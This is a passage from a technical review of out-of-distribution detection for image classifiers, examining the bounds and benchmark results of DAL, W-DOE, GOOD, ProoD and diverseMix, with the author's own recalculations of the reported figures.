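With unlimited data, this procedure would favour a radius of zero, because ordinary outlier exposure minimises $R_I+\alpha R_A$ and no robustly trained network can achieve a lower value (author's own argument). With finite data, a positive radius can still do better if it reduces overfitting to the auxiliary sample, but this benefit is separate from covering the mismatch.

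The candidate radii for DAL were 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. Combined with the candidate values for four other settings, they give 7,200 possibilities (author's own arithmetic). With the other settings fixed at their chosen values, the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 stays between 2.6% and 3.0% for radii from 0.01 to 10, then jumps to 95% at 100. If the radius determined how much of the mismatch the training covered, a thousandfold increase should have made more difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the region around the auxiliary outliers may not include the real outliers.

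### When the search can be certified

In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha and colleagues avoid the problem of incomplete searches by combining a smooth loss with a large enough $\gamma$. A loss is smooth if its gradient changes by at most some amount $M$ per unit of distance. The cost of movement must also be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Squared Euclidean distance has a curvature of 2, so subtracting $\gamma$ times that distance lowers the curvature of the objective by $2\gamma$. If

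$$2\gamma > M,$$

the penalised loss curves downwards everywhere. It then has a single peak, which gradient ascent with suitable steps will reach from any starting point.

With $m = 2\gamma-M$, the peak exceeds the current value by at most the squared length of the gradient divided by $2m$. Adding that amount to the current value therefore gives a valid upper limit on the peak, even if the search hasn't finished.

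In the two-class network, $M=1$. For an outlier with embedding 1 and $\gamma=1$, a single gradient step of size 0.5 reaches a penalised loss of 0.604, and the correction is 0.007. The true maximum must therefore lie between 0.604 and 0.611, and it is 0.608 (author's own calculation).

DAL does not meet the condition because its distance, the sum of absolute differences, grows linearly and has no curvature. But its search passes only through the final layer, where the outlier loss is smooth. If $D$ is the largest Euclidean distance between the final-layer weights of any two classes, $M$ is at most $D^2/4$. Replacing DAL's distance with the squared Euclidean distance and keeping $\gamma$ above $D^2/8$ would make the search certifiable (author's own derivation). The guarantee would still apply to embeddings, so the developer would have to know how far apart the trained network places the two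 kinds of outlier.

W-DOE already squares the distance, but its adversary changes weights throughout a ReLU network. The loss is not smooth in those weights, and the distance between embeddings is not necessarily convex in them. The loss is also not smooth when the search is over images, because ReLU units create kinks in it.

The condition also limits how large a shift the adversary can explore. In the two-class network, the slope of the loss is always below 1, so with $\gamma$ above 0.5 the best perturbation is shorter than 1 unit. For larger shifts, the dual formula still gives a valid upper bound, but an exact worst case would need a smaller $\gamma$, and the search would lose its guarantee. This is consistent with Sinha and colleagues, who claim only moderate robustness for little extra computation.

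### Guarantees for individual outliers

Another line of work bounds the detector's confidence around each outlier instead of working with distributions. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) introduced GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection). For an outlier $x$, GOOD computes an upper bound on the network's confidence over all images in which each colour value differs from the corresponding value in $x$ by at most $\epsilon$.

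It does this with interval bound propagation, which carries a lowest and a highest possible value for each number through the network. In a layer, the highest output combines the highest inputs for positive weights with the lowest inputs for negative weights. A ReLU unit replaces any negative end of an interval with zero. The intervals for the last layer's raw outputs bound the largest class probability.

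For example, take an image with two values, both 0.5, and let $\epsilon=0.1$. One hidden unit computes $x_1-x_2$ and another computes $x_2-x_1$. Both differences range from −0.2 to 0.2, so after the ReLU both intervals run from 0 to 0.2. Suppose there are two classes, and the raw output is five times the sum of the hidden units for the first and zero for the second. The interval for the first output runs from 0 to 2, which limits the confidence to 0.88. But the two units can never both be positive, so the output is at most 1 and the confidence at most 0.73 (author's own example). The limit is valid but loose, and the looseness can build up from layer to layer.

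GOOD therefore minimises the upper limit on the network's confidence on the auxiliary outliers during training, which pushes the network towards weights that keep the intervals narrow. The researchers report almost no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas certified robustness around in-distribution images usually lowers accuracy. They also trained a classifier of handwritten digits that separated digits from letters very well, although it had never seen a letter in training. The certified limits were also low on other outlier datasets.

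A guaranteed AUROC uses each outlier's upper limit in place of its score. In the earlier example with five in-distribution inputs and five outliers, the AUROC was 84%, and the outliers scored 0.95, 0.70, 0.45, 0.31 and 0.18. Suppose their upper limits are 0.98, 0.80, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30. The in-distribution input then scores above the outlier's upper limit in 20 of the 25 pairs, so the guaranteed AUROC is 80% (author's own example). An attacker who alters the outliers within the permitted range cannot lower the AUROC below 80%.

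These limits also bound the missed-outlier rate over a ball of distributions, those that can be reached by changing each colour value in the auxiliary outliers by at most $\epsilon$. For every distribution in the ball, the missed-outlier rate is at most the share of auxiliary outliers whose upper limit reaches the threshold. When that share is estimated from 10,000 held-out outliers, sampling error adds 1.2 percentage points to the bound at 95% confidence (author's own derivation). Neither DAL nor W-DOE provides such an upper bound.

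*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) introduced ProoD, which aims to keep this guarantee without reducing accuracy or ordinary detection performance. It also addresses inputs far from the training data, on which an ordinary classifier can remain highly confident. An earlier method, CCU, had solved that problem by adding density estimates for in-distribution data and outliers to the classifier, so that its confidence falls with distance from the training data. ProoD combines this property with certified limits on confidence near individual outliers.

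The optimal prediction in outlier exposure, which gives the classifier's probabilities a weight of $g(x)$ and the uniform distribution the rest, shows how a guarantee can leave the classifier almost untouched. If a separate and simpler network computes $g$, and interval bounds show that $g$ stays below $\bar g$ throughout the permitted range, then

$$\text{confidence} \le \frac{1}{K} + \bar g\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right),$$

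whatever the classifier predicts. With ten classes and $\bar g=0.2$, the limit is 0.28. Only the simpler network needs narrow intervals, so the classifier can be as complex as accuracy requires (author's own derivation).

### Small changes and new datasets

The permitted changes are much smaller than the difference between two datasets. At $\epsilon=0.01$, each colour value may change by at most 2.55 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Brightening a photograph by three levels takes it outside the certified range, and replacing a web photograph with a house number changes many of its colour values by far more than that. The largest permitted change to a 32-by-32 colour image has a Euclidean length of 0.55, or 1% of the greatest possible distance between two such images.

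A short calculation shows what the certificate implies about a change of dataset (author's own derivation). Let $W_{\max}$ be the Wasserstein-1 distance between $D_O$ and $D_A$ when the distance between two images is the largest difference in any colour value. Pair the deployment outliers with auxiliary ones by the cheapest plan. By Markov's inequality, at most a share $W_{\max}/\epsilon$ of the pairs are more than $\epsilon$ apart. Counting all of those as missed gives

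$$\text{missed-outlier rate} \le (\text{share of auxiliary outliers whose limit reaches the threshold}) + \frac{W_{\max}}{\epsilon}.$$

Even if every auxiliary outlier has a limit below the threshold, $W_{\max}$ must be at most 0.0005, about an eighth of one brightness level, to guarantee a missed-outlier rate of at most 5% at $\epsilon=0.01$. The bound exceeds 100% once the average pair is more than 0.01 apart. The certificate can rule out small manipulations of a known outlier, but the developer has to compute new limits on examples of any new kind of outlier.

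## Measured performance when training and test outliers differ

The theorems for DAL and W-DOE do not cover the networks that the two algorithms produce, so the case for either method depends on how well it detects outliers from datasets not used in training.

### DAL on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Wang and colleagues started from a Wide ResNet-40-2, a 40-layer image classifier trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data) on in-distribution images alone. They trained it for another 50 epochs with DAL, using Tiny Images as the auxiliary outliers, and used the maximum softmax score for detection. The test outliers came from five collections: house numbers (SVHN), textures, and three sets of scenes (LSUN, iSUN and Places365). The table gives FPR95 in per cent.

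| Test outliers | CIFAR-10, outlier exposure | CIFAR-10, DAL | CIFAR-100, outlier exposure | CIFAR-100, DAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 2.36 | 0.80 | 46.73 | 19.35 |
| LSUN | 1.15 | 0.90 | 16.30 | 16.05 |
| iSUN | 2.48 | 1.70 | 47.97 | 26.05 |
| Textures | 5.35 | 2.30 | 50.39 | 37.60 |
| Places365 | 11.99 | 7.65 | 54.30 | 49.35 |
| Average | 4.67 | 2.68 | 43.14 | 29.68 |

The house-number images and iSUN account for almost three quarters of the average gain on CIFAR-100 (author's calculation). Performance on LSUN hardly changes, and the CIFAR-100 detector still accepts nearly half of the Places365 scenes as in-distribution.

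Wang and colleagues also report a measure called FNR95. Their definition would make it always equal 5%, so it is presumably the share of in-distribution images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of outliers. On CIFAR-100, that share falls from 41% with outlier exposure to 27% with DAL, which still means false alarms on more than a quarter of in-distribution images.

DAL's lead over other methods that use auxiliary outliers is small on CIFAR-10. POEM, which selects the most informative outliers to train on, has an average FPR95 of 2.81%, 0.13 points higher than DAL's. DAL's percentages are all multiples of 0.05, which suggests that each test collection had 2,000 images. If so, the sampling error of DAL's average is about 0.16 points, which is larger than its lead (author's own calculation). On CIFAR-100, POEM's average is 34.77%, and DAL's lead of 5 points is too large to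 be explained by the choice of test images.

### How much of the gain comes from the worst-case search

In the headline comparison, outlier exposure and DAL differ in training length as well as objective, since outlier exposure ran for 10 epochs and DAL for 50. Each headline figure also comes from a single trained network. Further runs in the appendix help separate some of these effects. Each row of the table below gives the average FPR95 in per cent after one change.

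| Comparison | CIFAR-10, outlier exposure | CIFAR-10, DAL | CIFAR-100, outlier exposure | CIFAR-100, DAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | 4.67 | 2.68 | 43.14 | 29.68 |
| Mean of five runs | 4.00 | 2.62 | 41.48 | 30.17 |
| Outlier exposure for 50 epochs | 3.07 | 2.68 | 37.35 | 29.68 |
| DAL without its search, in place of outlier exposure | 3.33 | 2.62 | 36.47 | 30.38 |
| Energy score | 3.40 | 2.59 | 36.98 | 29.63 |
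| ASH score | 3.35 | 2.50 | 33.82 | 29.73 |
| Nearest-neighbour score | 5.50 | 5.04 | 53.14 | 50.46 |

#### Repeated runs

The five-run means here are recalculated because one of the averages printed in the paper is wrong. The paper gives an average of 1.08% for the fifth run of outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, but that run's five results average 4.08%. The misprint lowers the printed mean of the five runs to 3.40%.

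On both datasets, the headline figure for outlier exposure is worse than any of its five repeated runs, while DAL's headline figure on CIFAR-100 is the best of its five. Comparing the means of the five runs instead reduces DAL's gain over outlier exposure from 1.99 to 1.39 points on CIFAR-10 and from 13.46 to 11.30 on CIFAR-100. These remaining gains are many times larger than the variation between runs, so random seeds do not explain DAL's advantage.

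The main table's AUROC on CIFAR-100 probably contains an error too. The table lists 90.81% for Places365, but the five repeated runs all give between 88.7% and 89.0%. One of those runs matches the table in every other figure but has 88.81% for Places365. If the means of the five runs are used, DAL improves the average AUROC by 2.35 points instead of 3.65.

#### Training time

Training for 50 epochs lowers the FPR95 of outlier exposure to 3.07% on CIFAR-10 and 37.35% on CIFAR-100. This shrinks DAL's reported advantage over outlier exposure by about four fifths on CIFAR-10 and more than two fifths on CIFAR-100 (author's own calculation).

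Running DAL with no search steps gives a second estimate of the search's effect. Each outlier's embedding then changes only by the tiny random noise that normally starts the search, so the method is practically outlier exposure on DAL's schedule. Adding the usual ten steps lowers FPR95 by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.1 on CIFAR-100. The comparison at 50 epochs gives reductions of 0.4 and 7.7 points. The search therefore seems to lower FPR95 by about half a point on CIFAR-10 and six to eight points on CIFAR-100.

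Detection doesn't improve with a longer search, even though the search should come closer to the worst case. FPR95 on CIFAR-100 is 30.38% with 10 steps and 31.73% with 200. This difference means little, because DAL's default settings give values from 29.68% to 31.03% in different tables. The lack of improvement suggests that a few steps in a harmful direction provide whatever benefit the search has.

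#### The scoring rule

DAL's advantage also depends on how the detector turns the network's outputs into a score. The energy score is $\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, where $z_k$ are the outputs before the softmax. ASH removes many activations in a late layer before computing the score. The nearest-neighbour rule uses the distance from an input's embedding to the embeddings of training images.

On CIFAR-100, DAL's FPR95 is close to 29.7% with the softmax, energy and ASH scores. Outlier exposure improves from 43.14% with softmax to 36.98% with energy and 33.82% with ASH, which cuts DAL's lead to 4.1 points. The appendix does not combine ASH with 50 epochs of outlier exposure. Each change helps on its own, so the lead might be even smaller with both.

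Outlier training can also make a detection score much worse. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an embedding lies from the average embedding of each class, relative to the usual variation. On CIFAR-100, its FPR95 rises from 72% with the ordinary classifier to more than 95% after either outlier exposure or DAL.

### What changing the ball does

The radius also has a small effect on CIFAR-10 beyond DAL's chosen settings. The full grid also varies the upper limit on the penalty $\gamma$ and the rate at which $\gamma$ changes. For radii of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and limits of 0.5 or more, 118 of the 120 combinations have an FPR95 between 2.50% and 3.19%. Outlier exposure trained for 50 epochs has an FPR95 of 3.07%, which is within that range. At a radius of 100, all 48 combinations fail, with an FPR95 of at least 73% (author's own count).

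The failures also depend on the penalty. When its limit is only 0.1, every run with a radius of 1 has an FPR95 above 80%. Wang and colleagues explain that a weak penalty lets the perturbed outliers move into regions that belong to in-distribution data, so the network learns to be unconfident there too. The same conflict limits the robust guarantee, and in these runs it makes the detector ineffective.

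Replacing DAL's sum of absolute differences with the Euclidean distance barely changed its results, although the theory also suggests that the choice of distance should matter. In tests by Wang and colleagues, FPR95 rose from 2.68% to 2.81% on CIFAR-10 and from 29.68% to 30.20% on CIFAR-100. In an embedding with 100 coordinates, a Euclidean radius of 10 allows absolute changes that total up to 100, ten times the usual limit (this report's calculation). If Wang and colleagues kept the radius at 10, an exact worst case could have been far more severe. The near-identical results suggest that the step size and the number of steps limit the search more than the radius does.

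One experiment comes closer to the theorem's conditions. Wang and colleagues froze the feature extractor and trained only the final layer, so the distances between image embeddings could not change during training. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 50.09% with outlier exposure and 43.37% with DAL. With full training, FPR95 was lower for both methods, and DAL's improvement over outlier exposure was larger.

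With frozen embeddings, the exact worst case is equivalent to a penalty on the largest final-layer weight, as derived earlier. I suggest training with that penalty directly to see whether it produces the same 6.7-point gain. If it did, DAL's benefit in this setting would come from limiting the weights, and the search would be unnecessary.

### Outliers that resemble in-distribution data

Wang and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 detectors on three harder collections. LSUN-Fix is a reprocessed version of the LSUN scenes, and ImageNet-Resize contains shrunken ImageNet photographs. The table gives FPR95 in per cent.

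| Training method | LSUN-Fix | ImageNet-Resize | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 1.75 | 6.76 | 29.40 |
| DOE | 1.97 | 5.98 | 29.75 |
| POEM | 1.24 | 6.56 | 35.11 |
| DAL | 1.39 | 5.60 | 25.45 |

DAL has the best result on two of the three. On CIFAR-100, it improves detection mainly near the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution data, since AUROC rises only from 94.20% to 94.34%.

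The size of the mismatch between auxiliary and test outliers does not by itself determine how hard detection is. CIFAR-100 is by far the hardest of the eight collections for DAL's CIFAR-10 detector, even though its pictures came from Tiny Images, which is also the auxiliary set. The detector misses fewer than 1% of house numbers, which look much less like typical web photographs. CIFAR-100 is probably harder because it also resembles the in-distribution data. A picture of a bus (CIFAR-100) is hard to tell from one of a truck (CIFAR-10), however many buses the auxiliary set contains.

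### ImageNet

Wang and colleagues ran a larger test with ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, as in-distribution data and other classes from a larger version of ImageNet as auxiliary outliers. They started from a standard ResNet-50 classifier and trained it with DAL for five epochs. iNaturalist contains photographs of plants and animals, and SUN is another collection of scenes. The results below are FPR95 in per cent.

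| Detector | Textures | Places365 | iNaturalist | SUN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, softmax score | 66.58 | 74.15 | 72.72 | 78.70 | 73.04 |
| Outlier exposure, softmax score | 57.34 | 7.92 | 73.87 | 52.60 or 71.27 | 47.93 or 52.60 |
| DAL, softmax score | 55.49 | 5.83 | 74.23 | 50.76 | 46.57 |
| Ordinary classifier, ASH | 15.93 | 63.08 | 52.05 | 71.68 | 50.68 |
| DAL, ASH | 14.10 | 0.23 | 67.38 | 45.14 | 31.71 |

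The paper prints 52.60 for outlier exposure both on SUN and as the average, and the two can't both be right. If the average is correct, the SUN figure should be 71.27 and DAL's average gain is 6.0 points. If the SUN figure is correct, the average should be 47.93 and the gain is only 1.4 points (both gains are the author's own calculations). The larger gain is more plausible, because someone could easily have copied the average into the neighbouring column.

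Wang and colleagues' claim that DAL outperforms every baseline on ImageNet holds only with the energy or ASH score. With the softmax score, DAL's 46.57% is worse than POEM's 44.93% and DOE's 41.86%. The paper does not report outlier exposure with ASH on ImageNet, so we can't tell how much the worst-case search contributed to DAL's strong average of 31.71% with that score.

Training on the auxiliary outliers did not improve detection on iNaturalist with the softmax score. With ASH, it raised FPR95 on iNaturalist from 52% to 67%, even though the average fell by 19 points. The detector missed 0.23% of Places365 but 45% of SUN, although both are scene collections. Differences in how the collections store or resize images might explain part of that gap, as in the resizing failure described earlier, but the paper does not investigate the cause.

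### W-DOE and the choice of score

In *W-DOE*, Wang and colleagues report larger gains over outlier exposure, with average FPR95 falling by 8.33 points on CIFAR-10, 20.27 on CIFAR-100 and 24.55 on ImageNet. The CIFAR experiments use DAL's network architecture, but the auxiliary set is Tiny-ImageNet-200, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The six test collections are the five used for DAL, with LSUN counted twice because it appears in cropped and resized versions.

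W-DOE scores inputs by MaxLogit, the largest raw output before the softmax. The paper describes a separate comparison that applied MaxLogit to outlier exposure for fairness, which suggests that the main baseline uses the maximum softmax score.

MaxLogit can help with in-distribution images that fit two classes. Suppose a network with 100 classes gives such an image raw outputs of 10 for two classes and 0 for the rest, so its largest probability is 0.50. An outlier has a raw output of 5 for one class and 0 for the rest, so its largest probability is 0.60. The softmax score ranks the outlier above the in-distribution image, while MaxLogit ranks them correctly, with 10 for the in-distribution image and 5 for the outlier (author's own example).

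The five-run comparison uses MaxLogit for every method. The first three rows show the mean FPR95 in per cent, with the standard deviation across runs. The author calculated the last two rows.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 6.02 ± 0.13 | 35.17 ± 0.25 |
| DOE | 5.60 ± 0.28 | 26.48 ± 0.98 |
| W-DOE | 4.77 ± 0.24 | 23.55 ± 0.94 |
| Reduction from outlier exposure to W-DOE | 1.25 points | 11.62 points |
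| Share of the headline reduction that disappears | 85% | 43% |

The scoring rule therefore seems to account for about 7 of the 8 points gained on CIFAR-10 and 9 of the 20 on CIFAR-100, assuming that the headline runs of W-DOE performed like the five repeated ones.

It may also overstate the effect on CIFAR-10. In the DAL experiments, switching outlier exposure from the softmax score to the energy score, which is usually close to MaxLogit, improved results by only 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.2 on CIFAR-100. The headline baseline in *W-DOE* may also have been weaker for other reasons. Either way, 1.25 and 11.62 points are better estimates of what W-DOE's training contributes.

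The five runs also show how much of the improvement comes from the distance penalty, the main addition to DOE. On CIFAR-100, DOE accounts for 8.7 points and the penalty for 2.9; on CIFAR-10, the figures are 0.4 and 0.8. Both gains from the penalty are about five times their standard error, so they are unlikely to be chance (author's own calculation). However, the penalty could help simply by keeping the weight perturbation moderate, so the comparison cannot show that the gains come from covering a Wasserstein ball.

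With the penalty, the standard deviation between runs falls only from 0.28 to 0.24 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.98 to 0.94 on CIFAR-100, although Wang and colleagues say the penalty makes training much more stable. On CIFAR-100, W-DOE's results still vary almost four times as much between runs as those of outlier exposure.

The main text of *W-DOE* does not compare methods under a single scoring rule on ImageNet, so the reduction of 24.55 points cannot be divided in the same way. The DAL experiments suggest that the scoring rule could account for much of that reduction. After DAL training, changing only the scoring rule lowered average FPR95 from 46.57% to 39.45% with energy and to 31.71% with ASH.

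A low bound on $R_O$ also does not guarantee a low missed-outlier rate for MaxLogit, the detector W-DOE uses. The outlier loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, which do not change when the same number is added to every raw output. For example, a network could give every outlier a raw output of 20 for every class, so that its predictions for outliers were uniform and $R_O$ was zero. If each in-distribution image had one output of 15 and the rest at zero, a MaxLogit detector would accept every outlier before any in-distribution image (author's own example). Real networks need not behave like this, and MaxLogit evidently works well in the experiments, but the theorem cannot explain why.

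### The same method in different experiments

DOE's reported gain over outlier exposure varies widely with the experimental set-up. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation* reports that DOE lowers average FPR95 by 7.26 points on CIFAR-10 and 20.30 on CIFAR-100. When Wang and colleagues ran DOE for the DAL paper, with Tiny Images as auxiliary outliers, the reductions were 0.70 and 2.19 points. The five-run comparison in *W-DOE* found reductions of 0.42 and 8.69 points.

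The auxiliary set, test collections, training time and scoring rule are the more likely causes of the disagreement between the three papers. Unfamiliarity with the method can't explain it, because Qizhou Wang and Bo Han worked on all three. Here, these factors affect the results more than the differences between methods that papers usually present as progress.

The two later papers also allow a rough comparison of auxiliary sets. The table gives the average FPR95 (%) of outlier exposure, using the closest pair of scores available.

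| Auxiliary outliers | Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Images | Energy | 3.40 | 36.98 |
| Tiny-ImageNet-200 | MaxLogit | 6.02 | 35.17 |

Tiny Images does better on CIFAR-10, and the two sets are nearly level on CIFAR-100. The extra version of LSUN in the *W-DOE* tests could account for part of either difference. The earlier comparison by Bitterwolf and colleagues is better evidence because it used the same test collections for every auxiliary set. The 28-point gap between Tiny Images and OpenImages on CIFAR-100 is larger than any improvement in average FPR95 from DAL or W-DOE.

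### Chest X-rays

The medical test in *W-DOE* uses CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays labelled by condition. In the first of two tasks, the in-distribution classes are an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung, and the test outliers are fractures. In the second, the in-distribution classes are lung opacity and fluid around the lungs, and the test outliers are fractures and pneumonia. The auxiliary outliers are X-rays from the remaining classes. The network is a ResNet-50 with the settings chosen for the CIFAR experiments.

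W-DOE did best, but Wang and colleagues describe the performance of most methods as relatively low. They present the results only in a chart and do not state the size of the advantage, so it is hard to judge whether W-DOE would be useful in a clinic.

Mismatch is probably not the main difficulty here, because the auxiliary and test outliers are X-rays of the same part of the body from the same collection. They should be much closer to each other than web photographs are to house numbers. But a fracture may change only a small part of an X-ray, and in the second task the detector must accept lung opacities while flagging pneumonia, which usually appears as one. If the same image could carry either label, no choice of auxiliary outliers would separate the two (author's own argument).

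This test is still closer to real use than the other image benchmarks, because its outliers are conditions that a diagnostic system could easily encounter. The earlier experiments on rainfall, loans and radio signals are more informative about mismatch, because they compare detectors trained on different outliers while keeping the test outliers fixed.

### What the results say about the bound

Neither the DAL paper nor the main text of *W-DOE* reports the Wasserstein distance between auxiliary and test outliers for any real dataset. The only distances in *W-DOE*, and the linear bounds plotted against them, come from its simulation with Gaussian data.

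Checking the inequality $R_O \le R_A + L\,W(D_O,D_A)$ would require values for $R_O$, $R_A$, $L$ and $W(D_O,D_A)$, but the experiments report FPR95 and AUROC instead. The benchmark results therefore neither confirm nor refute the theorem. We can only use them to test whether its account of the mismatch helps explain which outliers a detector misses.

The differences between test collections give some evidence on that question. All else equal, a ball of radius $\rho$ lowers the mismatch term in the bound by $L$ times the smaller of $\rho$ and $W(D_O, D_A)$. If this reduction were the main reason for DAL's gains, all collections outside the ball should benefit about equally, and those inside it should benefit less (author's own argument). Averaged over five runs on CIFAR-100, FPR95 falls by 23.1 points for house numbers, 18.7 for iSUN, 9.9 for textures and 5.0 for Places365, and rises by 0.1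 for LSUN.

LSUN may have had little room for improvement, since outlier exposure already misses only 16% of its outliers. On Places365, outlier exposure misses 54%, yet DAL improved on that by only 5 points. These uneven gains do not contradict the bound, which limits a different quantity, but they suggest that distance from the auxiliary set explains little about where DAL helps.

A direct test would measure $W$ for each collection and compare the distances with the missed-outlier rates of a single trained detector. With only five collections, the rankings by distance and by missed-outlier rate would have to agree almost perfectly to be evidence of a link. If the rankings were unrelated, they would match exactly in 1 of 120 cases and differ by at most one swap of neighbours in 5 of 120, or 4% (author's own calculation). The test should also measure how close each collection is to the in-distribution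 data. Otherwise, a collection like CIFAR-100 could make distance from the auxiliary outliers look irrelevant, or even helpful.

A linear trend would not be convincing if the researchers created the intermediate distances by mixing. Suppose that they replace a share $\theta$ of the auxiliary outliers in a test set with deployment outliers. By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, the mixture is at a distance of exactly $\theta\,W(D_O, D_A)$ from $D_A$. For a fixed detector with missed-outlier rates $M_A$ and $M_O$ on the two kinds, the rate on the mixture is

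$$(1-\theta)M_A + \theta M_O.$$

Both quantities are linear in $\theta$, so plotting one against the other gives a straight line for every detector (author's own derivation). The line slopes upwards whenever the detector misses more deployment outliers than auxiliary ones, even if distance did not cause the extra misses. To test the theory, researchers would have to vary the outliers themselves, for example by gradually darkening each photograph, and check whether a larger DAL radius delays the rise in missed outliers.

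## Reducing the mismatch with more varied outliers or deployment data

Robust training leaves $D_A$ unchanged and guards against other outliers near it. A developer can instead change the training outliers, either by making them more varied or by collecting inputs the model receives in deployment.

### A bound based on disagreement

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (Yao, Han and colleagues, 2024) measures the mismatch by how far detectors that fit the training data can disagree with the ideal detector. Each detector $h$ accepts or flags an input. The training inputs mix in-distribution data with auxiliary outliers, while the test inputs mix it with deployment outliers.

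Let $H_A$ be the set of detectors with the lowest error rate on the training mixture, $h_A$ one of them, and $h_O$ a detector with the lowest error rate on the test mixture. With $N$ training inputs and probability at least $1-\delta$, the test error of $h$ is at most

$$\hat e(h) + \int |p_{\text{test}}-p_{\text{train}}|\,|h-h_A|\,dx + \sup_{h'\in H_A}\Pr_{\text{test}}\bigl[h'(x)\neq h_O(x)\bigr] + C_N + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2N}} + \beta.$$

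The terms are, in order:

- $\hat e(h)$, the error rate on the training inputs.
- The reducible error, which covers inputs where $h$ still disagrees with $h_A$, weighted by the difference between the test and training densities. Yao and colleagues expect good training to bring it close to zero.
- The shift error, the largest share of test inputs on which a detector that fits the training mixture can disagree with the ideal one.
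- The sampling error, made up of the Rademacher complexity $C_N$ and the square root.
- $\beta$, four times the lowest error rate that any detector could reach on the test mixture.

When a perfect detector exists, the shift error is the highest test error among the detectors that fit the training mixture perfectly. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example, with auxiliary means of 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, the worst boundary that fits the training data misses 15.8%, 84.2% and 100% of deployment outliers. If half of the test inputs are outliers, the shift error is half of each rate, or 0.08, 0.42 and 0.50 (author's own calculation).

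### Why variety shrinks the shift error

Adding new kinds of outlier to the auxiliary set leaves fewer candidate detectors, because any detector that fits the larger set also fits the original one. The largest disagreement among the candidates therefore cannot increase. In the Gaussian example, the boundary can lie anywhere between −1 and 2 when the auxiliary outliers have mean 3.5. Adding outliers with mean 1.5 narrows this range to between −1 and 0 and reduces the shift error from 0.50 to 0.08 (author's own calculation).

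The argument requires detectors flexible enough to fit every kind of outlier at once. Suppose a detector can only flag everything above, or everything below, a single boundary. The auxiliary mean is initially 1.5, and the developer adds outliers around −6 until they make up 80% of the auxiliary set. The best detector now flags everything below about −4 and misses every outlier on the other side, so the shift error rises from 0.08 to 0.50 (author's own example).

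Yao and colleagues avoid this by assuming networks that can approximate any detector. But such networks can also fit any labels on a finite sample, which makes $C_N$ about 1. Error rates can't exceed 1, so the bound then guarantees nothing (author's own argument). The theorem is more useful for explaining why variety matters than for guaranteeing a particular error rate.

Unlike the Wasserstein bound, the diversity bound has no Lipschitz constant or distance term, but it assumes that outliers and in-distribution data never overlap. With fully flexible detectors, the shift error equals the share of test inputs that are outliers from regions where $D_A$ puts no mass, however far away those regions are (author's own derivation).

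Shift error and Wasserstein distance can therefore rank two earlier examples in opposite orders. Changing one colour value by 0.001 in every photograph gives a Wasserstein distance of at most 0.001 but the largest possible shift error. If all deployment outliers belong to a kind that makes up 1% of the auxiliary set, the Wasserstein distance may be large, but the shift error is zero. A detector that misses this kind still does badly, and this raises the reducible error. With equal numbers of outliers and in-distribution inputs in both mixtures, the training error of 0.005 and the reducible error of 0.495 add up to the true test error of 0.5 (author's own calculation).

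### Mixing outliers with diverseMix

Collecting new kinds of outliers is expensive, so Yao and colleagues make them from existing ones. Their method, diverseMix, builds on mixup, a standard technique that averages two training images pixel by pixel. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each training step works as follows.

1. Draw 128 in-distribution images and 128 auxiliary outliers, and score the outliers with the current network.
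2. Pair the outliers at random. For scores $S_i$ and $S_j$, compute $s_i = e^{S_i/10}/(e^{S_i/10}+e^{S_j/10})$ and $s_j = 1-s_i$.
3. Draw a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 from the distribution $\text{Beta}(4s_i, 4s_j)$, and form the mixed image $\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j$.
4. Train the network to give the mixed images low scores.

A high score means the network still treats the outlier as in-distribution data. The average value of $\lambda$ is $s_i$, so an outlier that scores 10 points above its partner supplies 73% of the mixed image on average (author's own calculation). The mixed images therefore tend to contain more of the outliers that the network has not yet learned to recognise.

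The theory assumes that a sufficiently even mixture of two kinds of outlier belongs to neither kind and so counts as a new one. It also requires the mixture to be an outlier, which the proof does not establish. For example, if outliers lie around (4, 0) and (−4, 0) and in-distribution data lies around (0, 0), an equal mixture of the two kinds of outlier falls among the in-distribution data. This is probably less of a problem for images, because averages of photographs rarely look like ordinary photographs.

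Mixing also produces only points between existing outliers. In the Gaussian example with an auxiliary mean of 3.5, all auxiliary outliers lie between 2 and 5, and so does every mixture of them. The shift error stays at 0.50, and ordinary mixup leaves the Wasserstein distance at exactly 3 (author's own examples).

Zhu and colleagues introduced DivOE in 2023. It extrapolates from existing outliers instead of averaging them, and it learns changes to the outlier images, whereas DAL changes their embeddings. The table shows DivOE's FPR95 in the tests by Yao and colleagues, averaged over six collections of outliers, with other results from the same paper. The auxiliary outliers are small crops of ImageNet photographs.

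| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 9.66 | 19.54 |
| DivOE | 11.41 | 18.91 |
| POEM | 2.54 | 15.14 |
| Energy training, unmixed outliers | 5.43 | 16.30 |
| Energy training, random colour changes | 4.34 | 14.47 |
| Energy training, ordinary mixup | 4.00 | 12.56 |
| diverseMix | 1.92 | 8.51 |

DivOE does worse than outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, and its small gain on CIFAR-100 is well within its 2.59-point standard deviation across runs. These results come from a competing paper, so they are not the best evidence about DivOE.

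The fairest baseline for diverseMix is the same energy training with unmixed outliers. Mixing gives a lower FPR95 than this baseline, by 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.8 on CIFAR-100. Ordinary mixup accounts for a little under half of each reduction, and the score-based weights account for the rest (author's own calculation).

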